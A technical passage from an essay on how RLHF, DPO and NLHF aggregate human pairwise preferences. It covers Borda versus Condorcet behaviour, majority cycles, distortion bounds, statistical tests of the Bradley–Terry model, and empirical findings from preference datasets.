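In the table, the left side is 0.498 and the right side is 0.01. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, note that preferences derived from rankings must satisfy a family of such conditions, the Block–Marschak inequalities. A population in which each person follows a Bradley–Terry model also satisfies this inequality, because some distribution over rankings gives the same pairwise probabilities. Raters would have to judge different pairs by different criteria to produce the matrix, like the car buyer in the earlier example.

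Consistent raters can nevertheless come surprisingly close. Let p = P(A≻B), and draw both responses independently from μ. Against A or B as the opponent, B's win rate is lower than A's by p − 1/2. Against any other opponent it is higher by at most 1 − p, according to the inequality above. B can therefore rank above A only if

p < 1 − [μ(A) + μ(B)]/2.

For n equally common responses, the limit on this majority is 1 − 1/n, which is two-thirds for three responses and 90% for ten. Suppose there are ten responses, and 89% of raters rank A first and B second, while the other 11% rank B first and A last. If each response is compared once with each of the others, A wins 89% of the time against all nine, for an average of 8.01 wins. B beats A 11% of the time and always beats the other eight, for an average of 8.11 wins. The fit therefore ranks B first, although 89% of raters rank A first.

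The eight other responses can be similar, as long as the 11% rank A below all of them. A small minority can therefore decide the outcome by ranking A last when the pool contains many weak answers.

### When no response beats all the others

With no Condorcet winner and no ties, a majority prefers some other response to whichever one the policy settles on. In the even cycle, for example, the uneven sampling described earlier leads a weakly penalised policy to produce only y3, which loses to y2 by two to one.

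With uniform sampling, DPO returns π_ref for every β. This is harmless if π_ref is uniform, because no policy beats the uniform policy. But if π_ref produces y1 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, DPO returns that policy, even though always answering y3 beats it by almost two to one.

Restricting the comparison to policies at equal KL distance does not help detect this failure. The DPO policy is still π_ref, and no other policy has zero divergence from π_ref. The problem is that DPO uses none of the KL divergence the developer was willing to accept, however large that was.

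Munos and colleagues show that the result of RLHF can change abruptly when preferences form a nearly even cycle. Their population has three types of rater, each with a firm opinion on one pair and no preference on the other two. The first type prefers y2 to y1, the second y1 to y3, and the third y3 to y2. RLHF without a penalty always produces y1 if the first type is slightly less common than the others, and y2 if it is slightly more common. With shares of 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8%, RLHF produces y1, which loses to y2 about 65% of the time. The undefeated policy gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.348, 0.348 and 0.303, which change smoothly as the shares vary.

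Liu and colleagues argue that there is usually no Condorcet winner. Under the ranking model they use for their result on cycles, the probability that a panel of fixed size has a Condorcet winner tends to zero as the number of responses, n, grows. The probability falls roughly as 1/√n for a panel of three people, and almost as fast as 1/n for large panels.

This result also holds only for the panel. In the population the panel was drawn from, the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner, so a developer who wants to satisfy users in general would treat the panel's lack of a Condorcet winner as sampling error.

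### Disagreement under a correct Bradley–Terry model

If the policy is unrestricted and there is no penalty, the optimum under a correct Bradley–Terry model is to always produce the response with the highest score, which a majority prefers to every other response. Munos and colleagues show that if the policy is restricted, a majority can prefer another policy to the optimum. In their example, responses y1, y2 and y3 have strengths of 1, 9 and 2, so their scores are 0, log 9 ≈ 2.197 and log 2 ≈ 0.693. The policy must produce y1 exactly twice as often as y2.

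Producing y1 two-thirds of the time and y2 one-third of the time gives an average score of 0.732. Always producing y3 gives 0.693, so the mixture is optimal for the score. But y3 beats y1 with probability 2/3 and y2 with probability 2/11, and its win rate against the mixture is

(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99 ≈ 0.505.

Always producing y3 is therefore the policy that no other permitted policy beats. The two objectives differ because raising a response's score can raise the average score without limit, but cannot raise its probability of winning a comparison above 1. If the scores of y1, y2 and y3 were 0, 21 and 2, and the mixture had to contain y2 one time in ten, its average score would still be higher, 2.1 against 2, but y3 would beat it 79% of the time.

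A strict ratio between two probabilities may look artificial, but Munos and colleagues suggest a softer version. The policy first decides whether to produce y3, and a strong KL penalty then keeps the choice between y1 and y2 close to a two-to-one reference. Maximising a score therefore differs somewhat from winning comparisons whenever a developer uses a KL penalty or a limited network. The difference was negligible for U, V and W, and it tends to be small when the scores are close.

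### Strong transitivity and independent draws

As noted earlier, strong transitivity prevents the fit from reversing the majority order under any sampling distribution μ. To prove this, suppose that P is strongly transitive, that a majority prefers i to j, and that both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ. Then i does at least as well as j against every opponent k:

- If k is above both in the majority order, strong transitivity gives P(k≻j) ≥ P(k≻i), so P(i≻k) ≥ P(j≻k).
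- If k lies between them, P(i≻k) is at least 1/2 and P(j≻k) is at most 1/2.
- If k is below both, strong transitivity gives P(i≻k) ≥ P(j≻k) directly.
- If k is i or j itself, i does strictly better, because P(i≻j) is above 1/2.

Averaging over k gives B(i) > B(j), and the fitted scores have the same order as the Borda scores. Chen and colleagues prove the result for IPO, and it also holds for DPO's implicit rewards because both methods rank responses by Borda score. When the penalty is weak, the policy concentrates on the response ranked first in the majority order.

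The proof depends on independent draws. For example, suppose there are four responses, y1 to y4, and 60% of raters prefer each one to every later one, so the preferences are strongly transitive. If raters compare only y1 with y4, y2 with y3, and y3 with y4, the model can fit all three pairs exactly. With y4's score set to 0, the scores are 0.41 for y1, 0.81 for y2 and 0.41 for y3. The fit therefore ranks y2 first and predicts that 60% of raters prefer it to y1, when in fact 60% prefer y1. Adding a few comparisons of the missing pairs would not change the order.

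Even without strong transitivity, independent draws ensure that a Condorcet winner never comes last. The average Borda score, weighted by μ, is always 1/2 because every comparison has one winner and one loser, and a Condorcet winner scores above 1/2. For the same reason, a response that loses to every other by a majority never comes first. Chen and colleagues show that no stronger guarantee holds in general. For any number of responses above two, they construct a majority order without cycles in which a suitable μ can put the Condorcet winner in any position except last.

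Restricting the scores to linear functions of an embedding further weakens the protection against contradicting the majority. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fitted ranking to match the majority on every pair whenever the scores can express such a ranking. Earlier work had found violations by varying how often raters compared each pair, but Ge and colleagues find them even when every pair is compared equally often.

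They use the earlier counterexample, in which the best linear fit reverses the unanimous preference for c′ over its near-copy c. The six responses form three pairs of near-copies, and a majority of the voters rank them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. A linear score can reproduce this ranking, so the reversal also violates pairwise majority consistency.

### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can violate majority preferences. They argue that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses to a prompt, possibly a different person for each pair, and prove that the fit then satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

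The ranking again depends on the total number of wins. With one label per pair, every recorded preference is 0 or 1, so a Condorcet winner in these data has won all of its comparisons. It therefore has more wins than any other response and ranks first.

No finite scores maximise the likelihood of such data, but a squared penalty on the scores gives a finite solution without changing the order. With a penalty of λΣr(y)² added to the total loss, the condition for each response becomes

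Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + 2λ r(y) = number of wins of y + 1/2,

where the sum includes y itself. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so more wins still mean a higher score.

The theorem concerns the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, which may differ from the winner among raters in general. If a different, randomly chosen rater judges each pair of A, B and C, the possible results are as follows.

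| Recorded result | Probability |
|---|---|
| **A wins both comparisons** | 0.36 |
| **B wins both comparisons** | 0.38 |
| **C wins both comparisons** | 0.02 |
| **Cycle** | 0.24 |

B is the recorded winner slightly more often than A. In every row but the last, the fit identifies the recorded winner, as the theorem requires, but it selects the population's Condorcet winner only 36% of the time. If one rater judged all three pairs, A would be the recorded winner 60% of the time.

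The guarantee no longer holds when each pair is labelled repeatedly. As the number of labels per pair grows, the observed shares approach P and the fit approaches the Borda ranking. With 100 independent labels for each pair, B wrongly gets a higher total than A in about 90% of samples, and with 1,000 it almost always does.

Training can also have the effect of repeated labels when each pair is judged only once, because a reward model shares its parameters across prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts each have a short answer, a full one and a faulty one, and the network scores these three kinds of answer in the same way on every prompt. A single label per pair on each prompt then has the same effect as a thousand labels per pair on one prompt. The network can therefore converge to the Borda ranking even if the single-label assumption holds for each prompt. Since reward models are useful only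 because they generalise in this way, the theorem explains less of RLHF's practical success than Xiao and colleagues suggest.

They call the consistency "largely incidental" because it results from limited budgets, and they warn developers who collect several labels per pair. They propose replacing those labels with one per pair that records the majority's choice. The fit then ranks responses by the number of opponents they beat by a majority, which is the Copeland rule. A beats two opponents, B one and C none, so A comes first. A also comes first in the four-response matrix, where it beats all three opponents.

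The correction requires a developer to know which way the majority leans, and when the true preference is 60%, the majority of 25 labels is right only about 85% of the time. The new labels are also deterministic, so without regularisation the fitted scores diverge and β no longer constrains the policy DPO produces. A majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. For linear scores, Ge and colleagues prove that any rule based only on the direction of majorities must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. They avoid this with a version of the Copeland rule that treats unanimous preferences as constraints.

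### Whether the majority should decide

Defenders of the Borda ranking can reply that a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. In the A, B and C example, suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the 60% who prefer the short answer (A) value it at 1 and the full explanation (B) at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0.1 and B at 1. The average value is then 0.64 for A and 0.94 for B, so ranking B first serves people better even though A wins the vote.

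The same defence can be made in the colour example, where red is everybody's first or second choice and two of the five people put blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda as favouring such consensus candidates and suggests that this may be one reason aligned models often seem to give a safe, average answer.

But we can't tell from the comparisons that feelings are distributed this way. Suppose instead that the majority has no use for an explanation and values A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the minority is almost indifferent and values B at 1 and A at 0.9. The average values are now 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B. If people always choose the response they value more, both populations can have the same rankings and so the same preference matrix, in which case the fit puts B first in both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists neglect of an intense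 majority preference among Borda's weaknesses.

In place of intensity, Borda uses the number of sampled responses that a rater places between A and B, which depends on the developer's choice of candidates. If C's share of the draws falls from one-third to one-tenth, A overtakes B even though no rater's opinion of either answer has changed.

The reply has more force when choices are noisy, because people then choose more consistently when they care more. Let each person prefer x to y with probability σ(κ[u(x) − u(y)]), where u is that person's utility and κ measures how reliably they choose the better response. If κ is small, the logistic function is almost straight over the relevant range, and averaging over people gives

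P(x≻y) ≈ 1/2 + (κ/4) [average utility of x − average utility of y].

Borda scores then rank responses by average utility, as the defenders claim. But P(x≻y) is above 1/2 under the same condition, so a majority vote gives the same ranking, and the defence is strongest where the two methods agree.

For larger κ, Gölz and colleagues compare the rules by their distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. They prove that, if each person supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

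(κ/2)(1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

At κ = 5 this bound is about 2.5, so for some population even the best method achieves only about 39% of the possible average, because comparisons contain too little information about intensity. For large κ, NLHF's undefeated policy comes close to the bound, with a distortion of about κ/2. Borda's distortion is at least about κ, and the only upper bound Gölz and colleagues give for it is a multiple of κ².

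With a limit on the KL distance from π_ref, the difference becomes much larger. NLHF keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with κ. If the developer does not draw the two responses independently, that distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed κ. These results undermine the claim that Borda is the safer choice for average utility. But they concern worst cases, and Borda may still give the higher average in a particular population, such as the first one above.

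Neither rule gives much weight to a minority's preferences. Kim and colleagues consider two responses with almost equal support. Without a penalty, RLHF and NLHF both always produce the slightly more popular one, so a small change in opinion switches the entire policy from one to the other. They propose that a policy should give each response a probability related to the share of people who rank it first.

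For A, B and C, a fully proportional policy would produce A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Always answering A would beat that policy in 54% of comparisons, so a developer who wants to represent the minority must accept a policy that loses a majority vote.

Pairwise comparisons do not fully determine these shares either. The following population has the same preference matrix as the original one.

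| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 55% | A, B, C |
| 5% | B, A, C |
| 35% | B, C, A |
| 5% | C, A, B |

Here 55% of raters rank A first, 40% rank B first and 5% rank C first. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are compatible with the comparisons, then build the policy from the whole set of compatible shares.

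## How far real preference data depart from score differences

The preferences over A, B and C are invented, and real ones may be much closer to a Bradley–Terry model. To check, researchers can count majority cycles, estimate triangle sums, compare how well scores and unrestricted pairwise probabilities fit the data, or run a formal test. All four methods work best with several judgements of the same pair, but many preference datasets contain only one per pair.

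### How much data each measure needs

The number of observed cycles depends heavily on the number of labels per pair. Suppose that different raters judge each pair of three responses, and that the majority of the labels decides each pair. The three results then form a cycle this often:

| Labels per pair | 1 | 5 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U, V, W (Bradley–Terry)** | 18% | 8% | 0.2% |
| **Three equally good responses (Bradley–Terry)** | 25% | 25% | 25% |
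| **A, B, C (no majority cycle)** | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| **Even cycle** | 33% | 50% | 88% |

Only the even cycle has a majority cycle in its underlying preferences, and the cycles in the other rows come from sampling noise. With one label per pair, a Bradley–Terry model can produce cycles up to 25% of the time, so the 24% for A, B and C would not look suspicious. The 19-to-1 imbalance between the two directions of the cycle would be more informative, but detecting it takes many independent labels of the same three pairs.

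Sampling noise also inflates squared triangle sums. With k judgements of each pair, the variance of an estimated triangle sum is approximately the sum of 1/[k P(1−P)] over the three pairs. For U, V and W, 25 judgements per pair give a standard error of about 0.78, so the squared estimate averages about 0.6 although the true triangle sum is zero. A researcher who averages squared triangle sums has to subtract this variance. Strong preferences can make the estimate infinite. This happens if all 25 raters choose B over C, which has a 28% chance.

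Noise also inflates the gap between a Bradley–Terry fit and a model that gives every pair its own probability. For n responses, the unrestricted model has (n−1)(n−2)/2 extra parameters. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, standard likelihood theory implies that these parameters still reduce the average loss on the data used for fitting by about

(n−2)/(2kn) nats per comparison.

With ten responses and ten judgements per pair, this is 0.04 nats, more than half the true excess loss for A, B and C. A likelihood-ratio test allows for this effect. For A, B and C, the test would need roughly 20 judgements per pair for an 80% chance of rejecting the Bradley–Terry model at the 5% level.

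With only one judgement per pair, some departures are impossible to detect, however many pairs there are. Suppose raters prefer the first response in each pair either 70% or 30% of the time, with no pattern to which pairs have which rate. Single judgements then look like tosses of a fair coin, just as they would if the raters were indifferent. A second judgement of each pair would reveal the difference, because the two judgements would agree 58% of the time instead of 50%.

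### Why cycles become common as responses are added

Theoretical estimates of cycle rates depend on the assumptions made about individual raters. If each rater has a consistent ranking and all rankings are equally likely, a panel of three has a 5.6% (1 in 18) chance of producing a majority cycle among three responses. This probability rises to about 8.8% as the panel grows. If the result for each pair is instead an independent coin toss, the probability is 25%. Liu and colleagues note that Blin's 1973 analysis used such 50–50 pairwise probabilities and did not require anyone's preferences to form a ranking.

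Adding responses does not change the share of triples that form cycles, but it increases the number of triples. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so a large panel with random rankings would produce about ten cyclic triples on average. Liu and colleagues' theorem concerns the probability of at least one cycle, which is close to 1 for longer lists. A Condorcet winner also becomes less likely, existing in such a panel 91% of the time for three responses and 51% for ten.

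Garman and Kamien conjectured in 1968 that this second probability tends to zero as the number of responses n grows, and May proved it in 1971. Sauermann found the exact rate for odd-sized panels with random rankings in 2022. Liu and colleagues extend it to rankings with unequal weights, provided the weights stay within fixed bounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the probability falls as 1/√n for three raters, n^(−2/3) for five and 1/n for any even number. It falls faster for even-sized panels because a strict majority then requires a margin of at least two votes.

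A large pool of responses can contain many cycles and still be very close to a Bradley–Terry model, so none of these probabilities measures how badly scores fit. The population behind such a panel has exact Bradley–Terry scores, and when all rankings are equally likely, the panel's cycles consist of very narrow majorities. In a panel of m raters, the typical triangle sum is about 2/√m, or 0.06 for a thousand raters, compared with 2.08 for the even cycle.

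In the theorem, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues cite it as showing this for the number of annotators, but if the responses have different weights, adding annotators makes cycles disappear.

Consistent individual rankings also limit how strong a majority cycle can be. Each person who ranks y1, y2 and y3 agrees with either one or two of the statements y1≻y2, y2≻y3 and y3≻y1, so the shares agreeing with each statement sum to at most 2. The even cycle, with a 2/3 majority on each pair, reaches this limit. If a survey found a cycle with 75% majorities on all three pairs, some individuals would have to be judging inconsistently.

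### A formal test

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a test that combines the evidence from all pairs. The test uses a random walk that moves from response y to response y′ with a probability proportional to P(y′≻y). Let ρ(y) be the long-run share of time the walk spends at y. Under a Bradley–Terry model, ρ(y) is proportional to the strength exp(r(y)), and the walk moves from y to y′ exactly as often as it moves back. If the model is false, the walk can circulate. In the three-response example, it moves from B to A, A to C and C to B more often than in the opposite direction.

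The test statistic estimates the sum over pairs of

{ [ρ(y) + ρ(y′)] P(y′≻y) − ρ(y′) }²,

which is zero when the Bradley–Terry model holds. To estimate the squared probability without bias, Makur and Singh use the frequency with which two separate judgements of a pair both favour y′. Pairs with a single judgement therefore contribute nothing.

The departure of P from Bradley–Terry can be measured as the root-mean-square difference between P and the closest Bradley–Terry probabilities. If raters judge every pair of n responses k times, the smallest departure that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Two judgements of every pair among 100 responses therefore give about the same sensitivity as 20 judgements of every pair among ten, but require 9,900 judgements instead of 900. The result assumes that no preference is close to unanimous and requires many comparisons among the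 same responses.

The theory does not give a practical threshold for the statistic above which to reject the model, so Makur and Singh set one in two ways. In the first, they simulate data from random Bradley–Terry models. In the second, they find cycles of wins in the recorded data and reverse them, so that if V beat U, W beat V and U beat W, all three results switch. Reversing a cycle leaves every response's total wins unchanged, and under a Bradley–Terry model all sets of results with the same totals are equally likely. Recomputing the statistic after many such reversals therefore shows how much it varies when the model is true. The two thresholds agreed closely in simulations.

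Makur and Singh applied the test to one-day international cricket matches played by eight teams between 1999 and 2017. The statistic exceeded the threshold for most of the periods. They attribute this partly to home advantage, which their test also counts as a departure. If raters favour whichever text they see first, the test could likewise reject the model even if every triangle sum were zero. A study of text should therefore balance or pool the two presentation orders. It should also report the size of the departure, because with a large enough sample the test will reject the model even when the departure is trivial.

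### What the experiments on preference data found

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed counts for language-model responses. Their 7,497 four-response matrices from the HelpSteer ratings divide as follows.

| Type of matrix | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongly transitive** | 4,924 | 65.7% |
| **Majority cycle** | 118 | 1.6% |
| **Neither** | 2,455 | 32.7% |

The last row matters more than the cycle rate. Strong transitivity holds exactly when, for any two responses, one does at least as well as the other against every opponent. If it fails, two responses each do better than the other against some opponent, and a developer can put either one ahead by sampling mostly the opponent that favours it. The sampling distribution could therefore change the order of at least two responses in 34% of the matrices, although only 1.6% contain a cycle.

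These shares reflect the construction as much as human preferences. Raters scored each response separately instead of choosing between two. The method also switches attributes between pairs and treats a higher verbosity rating as a reason to prefer a response, though readers may not. Ties have the opposite effect, because two responses with equal ratings get a probability of exactly 1/2 and that pair cannot be part of a strict cycle.

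Chen and colleagues' two example matrices show how far apart the categories can be. In the strongly transitive matrix, all four triangle sums are zero up to rounding, so the Bradley–Terry model fits it exactly. In the cyclic matrix, two triangle sums are 3 and two are zero. If all pairs are equally common, the best scores for the cyclic matrix have an excess loss of about 0.08 nats per comparison, slightly more than for A, B and C. These scores rank response 2 highest, although response 1 beats it with probability 0.73.

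Dong and colleagues used three datasets of human preferences. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, and Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi. The researchers converted each person's ratings or rankings into pairwise preferences. Apart from ties, each person's preferences in these two datasets therefore form a ranking, so any misfit in the underlying population comes from disagreement between people. In MT-Bench, human evaluators compared chatbot dialogues directly, so inconsistency within one person's judgements could also contribute to the misfit.

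For each dataset, the researchers represented items with features from a pretrained sentence encoder, grouped items whose first d features were identical, and fitted one score per group. As d increased, the representation loss fell and the aggregation loss rose. This pattern appeared in Jester and Sushi with two encoders, and in MT-Bench with the only encoder reported. The researchers plot these losses but give no cycle rates or triangle sums.

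The rise in aggregation loss is weak evidence about the preferences themselves. The loss must start at zero, because a single group leaves nothing to rank, and with finitely many raters it would end above zero even if the Bradley–Terry model were true. The most informative value is the loss at full resolution, minus the part due to noise. The curves show that scores did not fit the observed shares exactly, but not that the error would change which response is chosen.

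Dong and colleagues also simulated repeated training on synthetic preferences, alternating between fitting scores and shifting the response distribution towards high-scoring responses. Over ten rounds, the total excess loss increased, while the aggregation loss rose or fell depending on the number of features. So retraining on the responses a policy favours does not reliably move the data towards a region where scores fit well.

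### Comparing scores with a pairwise model

A pairwise model takes both responses as input and predicts which one raters will prefer. It can represent any preference matrix, so one way to measure misspecification is to compare its predictions on new judgements with those of a scalar reward model. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, the difference between their losses equals the excess loss that no set of scores can remove.

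In practice, the pairwise model may do better for other reasons. For example, it can compare the two answers and detect an error that a model that processes them separately would miss. This advantage in representation can occur even if the true preferences have exact scores. To separate the two effects, a researcher can find the score differences closest to the pairwise model's log-odds and test both sets of predictions on the same judgements. Any remaining gap comes from forcing the preferences into scores.

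Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, use this kind of projection to rank language models. They estimate the preference probabilities for each prompt with any machine-learning method, project the log-odds onto score differences by least squares, and average the scores over prompts. They warn that errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the scores, and correct for this in a way that also gives valid confidence intervals. An estimate of triangle sums from a pairwise model would need a similar correction, because the model's errors rarely cancel around a triangle.

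Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing scalar and pairwise models. Suppose a scalar model orders 5% of pairs against the majority, and the majority on those pairs averages 60%. A perfect pairwise model would raise accuracy on them from 40% to 60%, which adds only one percentage point overall. Detecting that gain with 80% probability would take about 3,900 test judgements. The logistic loss is more sensitive because it also penalises wrong probabilities on pairs that the model orders correctly.

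A researcher can cheaply have a language model judge every pair in both orders many times, which removes most of the sampling noise. But the resulting triangle sums describe the judge, and a consistent judge may still disagree with people. Frauen and colleagues allow such a judge to supply extra predictions but correct its bias with human labels.

The win rates of DPO and REBEL against human-written summaries are good evidence that scores are useful, even if inexact. But neither experiment included an unrestricted pairwise model trained with the same data and compute, so the experiments don't show how much more of the preferences such a model would capture.

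### When a departure changes the winner

In log-odds regression, the error on a pair of responses is their triangle sum averaged over a random third response. The fit therefore reverses a majority preference exactly when this average exceeds the log-odds of the direct comparison. This threshold is about 0.04 for a 51% majority, 0.20 for 55%, 0.41 for 60% and 1.39 for 80%. The thresholds for the logistic fit are similar when preferences are not too strong.

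For A, B and C with uniform sampling, the average is 0.98 and the log-odds of A against B are 0.41, so B comes first. The margin is probably wider for an ordinary pair of responses. If the majority were the same size on every pair, the InstructGPT labelers' agreement rate of about 73% would correspond to an 84% majority and log-odds of about 1.65. But a developer choosing among several good answers often compares responses that differ much less, and a modest triangle sum can then determine the order.

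Makur and Singh prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking can differ from the Borda ranking even when preferences depart from a Bradley–Terry model by only order 1/√n on average. With a fixed number of judgements per pair, a departure this small is at the limit of what their test can detect. However, they derive the Bradley–Terry ranking from the random walk. Maximum likelihood would not produce this disagreement when all pairs are equally common, because it then always gives the Borda order.

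Different summaries of the same matrix can produce different winners. Frauen and colleagues' framework covers three of them: the log-odds projection, Borda scores and rank centrality, which is a random-walk score. For A, B and C, the first two put B first. Rank centrality, in the version they use, puts A first, with scores of 0.41 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.23 for C. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, all three would give the same order.

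Misspecification makes the size of score gaps unreliable whenever triangle sums are not close to zero, and it can plausibly change which of several close responses ranks first. The HelpSteer matrices suggest that such changes may be common, but the way the matrices were constructed makes the 34% figure uncertain. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues measured how often scores contradict a large majority in repeated human votes on the same language-model responses.

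When a particular choice matters, a direct vote between the two leading responses avoids the problem, because the result does not depend on which other responses were in the pool. About 200 judgements are enough to distinguish a 60% majority from an even split with 80% probability.
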